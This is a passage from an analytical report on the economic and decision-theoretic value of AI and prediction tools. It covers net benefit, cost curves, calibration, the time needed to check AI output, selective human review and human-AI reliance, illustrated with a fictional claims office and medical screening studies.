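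| 25% (3) | **0.0192** | 0.0172 | 0.0083 | −0.2667 |
| 50% (1) | −0.0125 | −0.0335 | −0.0550 | −0.9000 |

The curves for the reviewer with and without the tool cross at a threshold of 20.8%, where missing a fraud costs 3.8 times as much as holding an honest claim. Holding every claim becomes the best option below a threshold of 0.85%. If the office is sure only that the ratio is between 5 and 50, it can still be confident that the tool improves the reviewer's decisions. It can't be sure that the improvement is worth $80,000 a year, because that also depends on the error costs in dollars.

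An office that is uncertain about its error costs should average the costs, not the thresholds. Suppose holding an honest claim costs $100 and a missed fraud is equally likely to cost $200 or $3,800. Total error costs rise linearly with the cost of a missed fraud, so the expected saving is the same as if every missed fraud cost the average, $2,000. The thresholds for $200 and $3,800 are 33.3% and 2.6%, which average about 18%. A threshold of 18% implies that a missed fraud costs only $457, which would make the saving in error costs appear to be $0.58 per claim instead of $12.15.

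### Bringing back time and fees

The most obvious objection to net benefit is that it leaves out the cost of using the tool. A scan and a glance at a patient's records get the same score if they lead to the same decisions. Baker, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2012), in *Evaluating a New Marker for Risk Prediction Using the Test Tradeoff*, offer a way to put that cost back. The test tradeoff is the number of times someone has to use a tool to gain one extra net true positive:

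test tradeoff = 1 / increase in net benefit.

The claims office must use the tool on 1 / 0.006075, or about 165, claims per extra fraud caught. Each use adds a $0.50 fee and $8.00 of fixed costs but saves $2.00 of the reviewer's time, for a net cost of $6.50. The office therefore spends about $1,070 to gain a net true positive worth $2,000. This comparison is convenient for a manager who doesn't know exactly what catching a fraud is worth but is sure it is more than $1,070.

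The same calculation counts against adding the reviewer to the tool. Doing so raises net benefit by only 0.00345, so the office would pay for about 290 reviews per extra net fraud caught. At $8.00 each, those reviews would cost about $2,320, more than the fraud is worth. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* similarly concludes that a less informative medical test can be the better choice if it is cheap and has few side effects.

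Another method subtracts the cost of use from net benefit. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking doctors how many times they would use a perfect test to find one case. A doctor who would order at most 30 magnetic resonance scans to find one high-grade cancer should subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit of any model that needs a scan. The claims office would subtract $6.50 / $2,000, or 0.00325, which leaves a little under half of the tool's improvement.

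The test tradeoff becomes unstable when two tools perform almost equally well, because calculating it means dividing by a very small number. *A simplified MyProstateScore2.0 for high-grade prostate cancer* compares an 18-gene test with a cheaper 7-gene version. In one form of the test, doctors would need to run the larger panel about 230 times for each extra net cancer found, with a range of 126 to 1,369 after allowing for uncertainty in how the researchers prepared the data. The study concludes that the larger panel is not worth its extra cost. That is reasonable if even 126 panels cost too much for one extra net cancer found.

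### Cost curves and Brier curves

Computer scientists have a similar graph, the cost curve, which shows expected losses instead of benefits, so the lowest curve is best. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, compare a version of it with decision curves. Its horizontal axis is H / (H + M), the same as the threshold probability p. Its vertical axis is the expected cost of errors, scaled so that H and M always add up to 2:

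loss = 2 × [(1 − p) × b(1 − s) + p × (1 − b)f].

When both errors cost the same, each costs 1 and the loss is simply the error rate.

On this graph, a tool with a fixed sensitivity and false positive rate is a straight line. A tool that gives probabilities has a line for each possible setting. The cost curve follows the lowest line at each point, as if the user always knew the best setting. A Brier curve instead assumes that the user trusts the tool's probabilities and acts whenever the probability is at least p. The gap between the two curves is the loss caused by inaccurate probabilities.

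The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The score includes losses at every threshold from 0 to 1, so a urologist interested only in thresholds from 5% to 20% would do better to look at that part of the curve.

Millard and Flach show that

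net benefit = b − Brier loss / (2(1 − p)).

At any one threshold, b and p are the same for every tool, so the tool with the lowest Brier loss also has the highest net benefit. At the claims office's threshold, the loss is 0.0331 for the reviewer alone and 0.0215 for the reviewer with the tool. These losses assume error costs that add up to 2, while the office's add up to $2,100, so multiplying the unrounded losses by $1,050 gives the earlier figures of $34.75 and $22.60.

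The two kinds of curve can give different impressions of where a tool helps most. In an example from Millard and Flach with 100 cases, a new model catches 10 more positives than an old one at a threshold of 10%, and wrongly flags 10 fewer negatives at a threshold of 90%. The Brier loss falls by 0.18 at both thresholds. Net benefit rises by 0.1 at the lower threshold but by 0.9 at the higher one, where avoiding a false positive counts as much as nine true positives. Millard and Flach conclude that people can compare differences in Brier loss across thresholds, but not differences in net benefit.

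That conclusion assumes that H and M add up to the same total at every threshold, which may not be true of real costs. If the claims office knows that holding an honest claim costs $100 and is unsure only about the cost of a missed fraud, the total rises as the threshold falls. The office then has to convert either curve to dollars before it can compare the tool's value at different thresholds.

### When the probabilities are wrong

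Net benefit also depends on calibration, how closely a tool's probabilities match the real frequencies. In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by 10, so that a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and refuses a biopsy. Net benefit falls, although the AUC stays the same.

Rejecting a good model for a fault that is easy to correct may seem unfair, so Millard and Flach suggest adding a second decision curve that uses the best setting at each threshold. The gap between the two curves is the benefit that recalibration alone could add. In their simulated example, the gap was substantial for thresholds between 10% and 60%. The second curve somewhat overstates the achievable benefit because nobody knows the best setting in advance.

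A tool that gives only a yes or no can be useful over a narrower range of cost ratios than one that gives probabilities. Rousson and Zumbrunn fitted a model to 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. Users who could apply their own thresholds to the model's probabilities would benefit at thresholds from about 15% to 50%. Rousson and Zumbrunn then fixed the cut-off at 30.6%, which gave the highest Youden index. As a user's threshold moved away from this cut-off, the net benefit quickly fell below that of treating everyone or no one. A buyer who is unsure of the cost ratio, or expects it to change, should therefore ask the vendor for probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers.

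Buyers should also check whether the vendor drew the decision curve from the data used to build the model, because that would make the model look better than it is. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues describe a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, 10% of whom have the condition. Its AUC is typically about 0.70 on those patients, but on new patients it would be 0.50, no better than chance.

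### Who sets the ratio

A net benefit figure depends on someone's opinion of how bad each type of error is relative to the other. Vickers and colleagues accept that this ratio is subjective and reply that plotting net benefit across a range of thresholds makes the disagreement visible. They add that a tool is no use to anyone who has no threshold, because a patient without one who is told that the risk is 40% would not know whether to act.

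The reply is weaker when one group chooses the range and another suffers the errors. NG12, a guideline for investigating suspected cancer, aims to identify patients with a risk of at least 3%. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* interprets this threshold as the guideline group's judgement of the relative value of the outcomes. A 3% threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The group also considered the risk of overloading hospitals with referrals. A worried patient may not care about the hospital's workload and might want a lower threshold.

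The ratio also depends on which harms people count. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* estimates costs for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, from the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. The cost is 95 for a missed malignant tumour, 15 for one that doctors find and 5 for a benign tumour treated as malignant, so M is 95 − 15 = 80. If leaving a benign tumour alone costs nothing, H is 5 and the threshold is 5 / 85, or 5.9%, well below the 10% at which the model recommended advanced surgery in the earlier test. Including lesser complications or the hospital's expenses could raise H and bring the threshold closer to 10%.

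The $100 cost of holding an honest claim counts only the claims office's own cost. Suppose the customer, who may have to wait weeks for money to repair a car, loses another $400. H is then $500, so a missed fraud is only four times as bad as holding an honest claim, and the threshold rises to 20%. The reviewer with the tool still has a slightly higher net benefit than the reviewer alone, 0.0235 compared with 0.0231, but the saving in error costs falls from $12.15 to $0.75 per claim. After time, fees and fixed costs, the tool gains the office $56,500 a year but produces a loss of $57,500 a year when customers' costs are included.

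## Human time: consulting, checking and choosing which cases to review

The claims office already pays for its reviewer by the minute, so time is easier to price than the harm of holding an honest claim. It is harder to predict how many minutes a claim will take once the reviewer has a tool. The tool may replace some of the reviewer's work, but the reviewer then has advice to read and check. With a tool, the minutes per case in the decision cost are

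time per case = time to read the advice + time to check it
+ share of cases redone × time to redo one
+ false alarms per case × time to handle one
+ interruptions per case × time to recover from one.

The last two terms can be the largest for a tool that sends alerts. In the earlier study of the Epic sepsis model that counted every alert, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. As an invented example, suppose a nurse needs three minutes to look into an alert and two more to return to the interrupted task. Finding one true case then takes 25 × 5 = 125 minutes of nursing time. If the hospital timed only the three minutes spent looking into each alert, it would count 75 minutes.

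Each minute of staff time should appear in the equation only once. If the $100 cost of holding an honest claim already includes the time needed to release it, the office should leave that time out of the decision cost.

### Trying the tool first

Suppose a person asks a tool to do a task, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let *g* be the time the tool takes, *v* the time to check its output, *h* the time to do the task by hand and *q* the probability that the output is good enough. The expected time is

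g + v + (1 − q)h.

This is less than h if g + v is less than qh, so trying the tool saves time if

q > (g + v) / h.

The break-even success rate is therefore the time spent on an attempt divided by the time the task takes by hand. By the earlier estimates for Nevada's unemployment appeals, a draft and its review take at least 15 minutes. For an appeal that takes two hours by hand, the break-even rate is at least 12.5% (15 / 120). For a ten-minute appeal, it would be at least 150%, which no tool can reach.

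*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to estimate what OpenAI's models could save professionals. Experts in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared the models' results with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Across the 220 tasks analysed, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. The success rate in the table is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's version.

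| Model | Success rate | Speed-up with no checking | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, 90 times as fast as a professional. If the professional spends 109 minutes checking each output and redoes the 61% that fail, at 404 minutes each, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. Trying a model first saves time only if its success rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o's rate is well below that, and trying it first adds an hour per task for the professional.

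The last column assumes that the professional keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough. On average that takes 1/q attempts, so the expected time is (g + v) / q. This time is below h under the same condition as before, so repeated tries help the three better models and make GPT-4o much worse.

That column is based on the assumption that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the models, because a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and check faster with practice. But it could also overestimate them. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and never on the rest, each repeated try would waste nearly two hours.

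The definition of success matters more. A professional can often use a result that is slightly worse than a colleague's. When further experts rated the GPT-5 results that had lost, they judged about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, so at most 18% of all its results were unfit for use. If professionals redid only those, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, less than half the time by hand. Other employers may be stricter. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

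Newer models have replaced all four in the table and should succeed more often, but the time spent checking limits how much time they can save. If GPT-5 had succeeded every time, a professional who still checked each result would have worked about 3.6 times as fast (404 / 113.5). Saving more time than that would require faster or less frequent checking.

The equation also assumes that checking finds every failure. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. These were about 3% of GPT-5's rated failures, or at most 1.8% of all its results. GPT-5 saves about $54 per task when it gets one try. If professionals overlooked one catastrophic mistake in ten (an invented figure), that saving would disappear if each overlooked mistake cost about $30,000.

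### Measured times

GDPval calculates its savings from separate measurements of the time spent doing and checking work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured the total time directly, in a randomised trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen software developers listed 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI tools. When allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

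Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Screen recordings suggest some reasons. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but the reduction did not make up for the new work.

The break-even formula helps explain why experts gained so little. People who know a project well do tasks by hand faster, so h is small and the tool has to succeed more often to break even. The slowdown was larger on tasks that the developers knew better, although Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about these subgroups.

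The developers didn't notice the slowdown. Before the trial they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Staff who are asked how much time a tool saves may therefore report a saving even when the tool slows them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call its results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In the raw figures from METR (2026), AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. The trial therefore missed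 many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true savings were probably larger.

The trial also had trouble measuring time, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. For them, most of g was not lost time. An office should count the minutes when a person is waiting and can do nothing else, plus any time lost switching between tasks.

Other methods give higher figures but weaker evidence. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long each task in 5,305 records of coding-agent work by seven of its technical staff would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In a METR (2026) survey, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because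 they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured savings.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant an AI model, which avoids the problem of people being reluctant to work without one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is the right comparison for a company that already uses the older model, but it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

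A tool that slows people down can still be worth buying. Suppose the claims office's reviewer took 19% longer with the tool than without it, spending 11.9 minutes per claim instead of the assumed 8. If error rates stayed the same, the office would still gain $17,500 a year after fixed costs, because the additional frauds caught are worth more than the lost time. The gain would fall to zero only at 13.65 minutes per claim.

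### Why a worker may check too little

The person who checks a tool's output may not bear the consequences of a missed error. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model how a rational worker behaves in that position. The worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. A worker who delegates chooses a checking effort *s* between 0 and 1, and redoes the task if the check finds an error.

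Let p_a be the probability that the AI system gets the task right, p_w the probability that the worker does, and φ the share of AI errors that the check finds. A delegated task succeeds with probability

p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w.

A worker who puts more effort into checking finds more errors, but each additional bit of effort yields fewer than the last. Huang and colleagues model this with formulas such as φ = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's skill at checking.

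The worker gains from a success, loses from a failure and bears the full effort cost. The institution also gains and loses, usually by larger amounts, but bears only part of the effort cost, for example through pay. In the paper's illustrative figures, a success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, a failure loses them 6 and 12 respectively, and the institution bears 30% of the effort cost. The AI system is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%.

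Suppose also that doing the task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 3 and checking with full effort lowers it by 1. At full effort, a poor checker (α = 0.25) finds a third of the AI's errors and a good checker (α = 1) finds two thirds.

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Value to worker | Value to institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 1.50 | 6.60 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
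| Poor checker: delegates, checks as much as suits the worker | 68% | 3.14 | 5.64 |
| Poor checker: delegates, checks with full effort | 74% | 2.98 | 6.77 |
| Good checker: delegates, checks as much as suits the worker | 80% | 3.93 | 8.38 |

The poor checker does best by delegating the task and checking with 29% of full effort, which finds 13% of the AI's errors. The worker gets about twice as much value as from working by hand, but the institution is worse off than before it had the AI system. Full effort would have made the institution slightly better off. The worker has no reason to check that hard, because turning a failure into a success is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, while all the effort falls on the worker. A worker who could find fewer than about 28% of the errors at full effort would not check at all.

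The good checker's choice benefits both sides. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI makes skill at checking more important than speed at doing the work, and so widens the gap between workers. They also prove that a small change in the AI system or the worker's skill can switch a worker abruptly between delegating every task and delegating none. This happens because, for any given amount of checking, the worker's gain is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is either all or none.

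A more accurate AI system doesn't always solve the problem. Each check is less likely to find an error, so workers may check less or start delegating tasks that were better done by hand. Changing workers' incentives can also make the institution worse off over some ranges.

These results come from a model of rational workers and don't show how large the effect is in real offices. It could be larger if people over-rely on the tool, trusting its advice more than it deserves. Even without over-reliance, the fact that staff like using a tool doesn't show that their institution gains from it.

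### When supervision pays

An institution can instead pay a supervisor to check the tool's decisions. The essay by Mateos-Garcia on Robohub gives a condition for when this is worthwhile, using the same accuracy *a*, reward *r* and penalty *p* as its model of a single decision. Here *k* is the share of decisions that the supervisor checks, and cs(k) is the cost of supervision per decision. The supervisor corrects every error in the decisions checked, so the expected value is

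Es = ar + (1 − a)kr − (1 − a)(1 − k)p − cs(k).

The second term is the reward from errors the supervisor corrects, and the third is the penalty for those left uncorrected. The essay's equation 4, as printed, has k instead of (1 − k) in the penalty term, which would apply the penalty to the corrected errors. Its equation 6 has the right factor.

Without supervision, the expected value is ar − (1 − a)p. Subtracting this from Es shows that supervision is worthwhile if

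(r + p)(1 − a)k > cs(k).

Correcting an error gains the reward and avoids the penalty, so it is worth r + p. The left side multiplies this by the probability that a decision is wrong and the supervisor checks it.

In the earlier example of video recommendations, a good recommendation earned 10 cents, a bad one cost 2 cents, and 40% were good, so a check is worth 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 cents. A supervisor who costs $1 a minute would have to finish the check within just over four seconds to break even.

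In the invented example of a control system at a nuclear power station, a right decision is worth $1,000, a wrong one does $10 million of damage, and 99.9% of decisions are right. A check is worth about $10,000. But even if a supervisor caught every error, each decision would be worth only $1,000 before the cost of the check. If a check costs $5,000, supervising the system is much better than letting it run alone, but the operator would do better not to use it at all. The condition can't show this, because it compares supervised automation only with unsupervised automation.

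Mateos-Garcia assumes that supervisors make no mistakes, but acknowledges that real ones do. If a supervisor finds only half of the errors, a check is worth half as much, minus the loss from any correct decisions the supervisor overturns. Supervision also protects against a sudden fall in accuracy. If a tool's accuracy drops from 99% to 95%, each check finds five times as many errors, and the supervisor can warn everyone else.

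If every check takes the same amount of time and the supervisor picks decisions at random, k cancels from both sides of the condition, so the institution should check either every decision or none. Checking only some makes sense if the supervisor can pick the ones most likely to be wrong.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A tool that estimates its own chance of being right can make that selection by abstaining on doubtful cases and passing them to a person. The standard rule for when it should abstain is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If the tool is right with probability q, it should pass the case to a person when

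(1 − q) × error cost > cost of review.

The tool should decide a case itself only when the expected cost of its error is no more than the cost of a review. If an error costs $200 and a review costs $8, its answer must have at least a 96% chance of being right. This assumes that the reviewer is always right. If not, the cost of a review should include the expected cost of the errors that remain after it.

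Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, turn the same reasoning into a score for comparing tools:

value per case = (right answers − ω × wrong answers) / number of cases.

An abstention scores zero. The penalty ω is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one, both measured against abstaining. In the example above, a right answer saves the $8 review and a wrong one loses $200 − $8 = $192, so ω is 24. Answering is worthwhile if q is greater than ω(1 − q), which gives a threshold of

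ω / (ω + 1).

With ω at 24, this is 96% again.

Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, write the score in terms of the share of cases ρ that the tool passes on and its accuracy α on the rest. (Here α has nothing to do with skill at checking.) With ω for the penalty,

value per case = (1 − ρ) × (α − ω(1 − α)).

A score of zero means the tool is worth no more than sending every case to a person, and a negative score means it does harm. Suppose a company uses a tool to sort customers' requests, and sending one to the wrong place does ten times as much harm as sorting one correctly does good. A tool that sorts every request with 90% accuracy scores 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.1. A tool that sorts only 60% of requests, but gets 98% of those right, scores 0.6 × (0.98 − 10 × 0.02) = 0.47. The company should buy the second tool, even if it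 would be less accurate than the first if it had to sort every request.

Ranking tools by plain accuracy is the same as setting ω to zero, which Sayin and colleagues call probably one of the worst choices possible. In their experiments, choosing a model by standard performance measures often led to the wrong choice, and simple models with accurate probabilities often had more value than complex models that were hard to calibrate.

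A tool must separate easy cases from hard ones as well as give accurate probabilities. Suppose one tool gives every answer an 80% probability of being right, while another gives half its answers 99% and the rest 61%. If these probabilities are accurate, each tool is right 80% of the time. If ω is 9, the threshold for answering is 90%, so the first tool never answers and scores 0. The second answers half of the cases and scores 0.5 × (0.99 − 9 × 0.01) = 0.45. Casati and colleagues recommend plotting the score against ω, so that buyers who weigh errors differently can see which tool suits them.

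A tool can also shorten the review by explaining why it abstained. Wang (2026), in *DATUM*, describes a system that checks language models' reasoning about geographical questions. It reached a verdict in 87% of 585 cases. On those, its F1 score for detecting wrong conclusions, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, was 0.95 out of 1. For each of the other 13%, it gave a reason for abstaining, such as missing data, so that a person would know where to start.

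### Reviewing 30% of the claims

In the claims office's earlier comparison, adding the reviewer to the tool saved $6.90 per claim in errors but cost $8.00 in reviewing time. The office could instead let the tool decide most claims and send the reviewer only the 30% it is least certain about. If this keeps 80% of the reviewer's improvement over the tool alone, errors cost $29.50 − 0.8 × $6.90 = $23.98 per claim, and reviewing costs an average of 0.3 × $8.00 = $2.40.

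| Cost per claim | Errors | Reviewer's time | Tool's fee | Total | Yearly gain over the reviewer alone, after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $29.50 | $0.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $67,500 |
| Review a random 30% | $27.43 | $2.40 | $0.50 | $30.33 | $64,200 |
| Review the least certain 30% | $23.98 | $2.40 | $0.50 | **$26.88** | **$98,700** |
| Review every claim | $22.60 | $8.00 | $0.50 | $31.10 | $56,500 |

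Reviewing the least certain 30% of claims costs less than any other arrangement. Each review costs $8.00. Reviewing a claim in this group prevents an average of $18.40 in errors, compared with only $1.97 for the remaining 70%. If the office picked claims at random, each review would prevent an average of $6.90 in errors, less than it cost.

The 80% is an assumption the office would have to test. Selective review is better than no review as long as it keeps more than about 35% of the reviewer's improvement. It could keep less than that if the tool is confident when it is wrong, because the reviewer would then never see the worst errors. Doubtful claims may also take longer than average to review. At 12 minutes each, the total would rise to $28.08 per claim, and at 18.4 minutes selective review would lose its advantage over no review.

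The office also has to define "least certain" correctly. It should rank claims by how much a review is likely to reduce the expected cost of errors. Ranking them by how close their fraud probability is to 50% would make a claim with a 5% chance of fraud look almost settled. But the expected error cost is highest at the office's threshold for holding a claim, 4.8%, where it is about $95 whether the office holds the claim or pays it. At a probability of 50%, the tool holds the claim, and the expected error cost is only $50. At 1%, it pays the claim, and the expected error cost is $20.

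Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from selective checking in a different problem. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* describes how to test, at the lowest cost, whether the share of items with some property in a large collection is at a lower or a higher level, such as the share of AI-written programs that work correctly. For each item, the method decides whether to ask an AI judge, a person, or the AI judge first and then a person.

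In simulations that varied the price of human review, the method cost up to 36% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. It relied almost entirely on people when their time was cheap and on AI when it was very expensive, so it saved the most at prices in between. These savings are for drawing conclusions about a whole collection, and an office deciding individual claims might save more or less.

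### When nobody is free to act

An alert has no value if nobody is free to act on it. Under the equation so far, an organisation can buy as many minutes of staff time as it needs at a fixed price, but a hospital ward has only so many nurses on duty. Once they are all busy, another alert either goes unanswered or takes a nurse away from someone else.

*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) examines how limits on clinicians' time affect the value of a prediction. It uses records of 19,331 surgical admissions to a Los Angeles hospital, 969 of which were followed by the patient's return through the emergency department within 30 days. In the simulation, a clinician can see eight patients a day on certain days of the week, and sees those with the highest predicted risk of returning.

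The simulation compares four models. Two are regressions, one with laboratory results and one without, which can predict a patient's risk as soon as surgery is over. The other two, LACE and HOSPITAL, are established scores that require the length of the patient's stay, so the clinician can use them only on the day of discharge. The table gives the number of patients who were seen by the clinician and later returned.

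| Model | AUC | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with laboratory results | 0.85 | 258 | 423 | 672 |
| Regression without laboratory results | 0.73 | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| LACE | 0.74 | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.72 | 86 | 173 | 437 |

The last three models rank patients about equally well and have almost the same net benefit at a threshold of 10%. Yet on a Monday-only schedule, the regression without laboratory results finds 70% more returning patients than LACE. A patient who goes home on a Tuesday never gets a visit under LACE, however high the score, because the clinician isn't there that day. AUC and net benefit don't measure whether a prediction arrives while someone can use it.

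A better ranking helps most when the clinician has little time. Adding laboratory results to the regression lets the clinician see 66% more returning patients with one day a week, but only 34% more with five days, because a poor ranking does less harm when the clinician sees many patients. If the clinician could see everyone, all four models would give the same result.

Adding staff also brings smaller and smaller gains. Mišić and colleagues assume that a visit prevents 10% of returns to hospital. With the best model, the net saving over the whole period of just over two years is about $302,000 for Mondays only, $469,000 for two days a week and $524,000 for five. Going from two days to five costs another $309,000 in clinician time and adds only $55,000 to the net saving. If a visit prevented only 5% of returns, the net savings would be about $115,000, $162,000 and $35,000, so two days would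 be the best schedule. LACE and HOSPITAL would then lose money on all three schedules.

The 10% is an assumption, because the hospital had no such programme at the time of the study. The savings estimate also excludes the cost of setting up the models and uses national averages for the cost of a return. The comparison between schedules is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

Reviewing 3,000 of the claims office's 10,000 claims takes 24,000 minutes, or 400 hours a year. If the reviewer had only 200 hours, the office could review the 1,500 claims where a review prevents the most errors. That would keep at least half of the benefit of reviewing 3,000, so the total cost would be at most $28.44 per claim, which is still less than the cost with no review.

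The office would have to let the tool decide the other 1,500 doubtful claims. If it sent them to the reviewer, they would wait in a queue that grew all year, and the office would have to add the cost of that delay to every claim in the queue.

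## The error rate of the person and the tool together

Every comparison so far has assumed that the claims office's reviewer, with the tool's advice, catches 85% of frauds and wrongly holds 8% of honest claims. The reviewer alone catches 70% and wrongly holds 5%, and the tool alone catches 80% and wrongly holds 10%. These separate rates aren't enough to calculate the joint rates, which also depend on whether the two make mistakes on the same claims and on what the reviewer does when they disagree.

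If a tool only gives advice, a person still makes the decision, so the equation should use the error rates of the person using the tool. A vendor's test of the tool alone doesn't measure those rates.

### Same error rates, different results

The table shows what errors would cost per claim under three ways of combining the reviewer's judgement with the tool's. For comparison, errors cost $34.75 per claim with the reviewer alone and $29.50 with the tool alone.

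| How the office decides | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors are independent | Errors overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a claim if either flags it | $29.50 | $19.78 | $14.25 |
| Holds a claim only if both flag it | $34.75 | $44.48 | $50.00 |
| Always sides with whichever is right | $24.75 | $6.48 | $0.00 |

When the tool's and the reviewer's errors are independent, the reviewer is as likely to catch a fraud that the tool misses as any other fraud. An office that holds every claim that either flags misses 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of frauds, but holds 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5% of honest claims. If it holds only the claims that both flag, it catches 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of frauds and holds 0.5% of honest claims. Missing a fraud is so expensive here that requiring both to agree is worse than using the tool alone, however much their errors overlap.

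When the reviewer and the tool disagree, no real reviewer could always side with whichever is right. The rates assumed for the reviewer with the tool give an error cost of $22.60. This is plausible, but the table includes costs well above and below it, so the office has to measure the rates.

People may also share more of the tool's errors once they start using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. The readers' median sensitivity to cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. If the office reviewer's sensitivity fell by the same proportion, the reviewer would catch 38% of the frauds that the tool missed, not 70%. Holding every claim that either the reviewer or the tool flagged would then catch 88% of frauds instead of 94%. The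 study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening is uncertain.

Wrong advice can do more damage than a missing prompt. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher share than a tool in clinical use would get wrong.

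Advice can also reduce one kind of error and increase the other. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that, on 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity from 81% to 75% and their false positive rate from 33% to 14%. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed, for a net loss of 23, but they wrongly flagged 71 fewer healthy women. On this set of mammograms, the AI support was worthwhile only if missing a cancer was less than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

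When radiologists originally read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, they caught 61% of the cancers and wrongly flagged only 2% of the healthy women. People's error rates can therefore depend on how common the condition is in the cases they see, so an office that tests its staff on an unrealistic mix of cases may get the wrong rates for both arrangements.

Even the same tool accuracy can produce opposite results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks:

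| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds were more accurate with the AI's help than either they or the AI were alone. People whose accuracy on hotel reviews was close to chance also did better with the AI, but they would have done better still by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

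### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance is how much a person follows a tool's advice. Over-reliance means following it more than is best, and under-reliance means following it less than is best. Researchers often apply these words to single cases, where accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this mistakes bad luck for a bad decision. If advice has a 90% chance of being right, a reviewer with no better information should follow it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the tool's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. A higher level is over-reliance,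 and a lower one is under-reliance.

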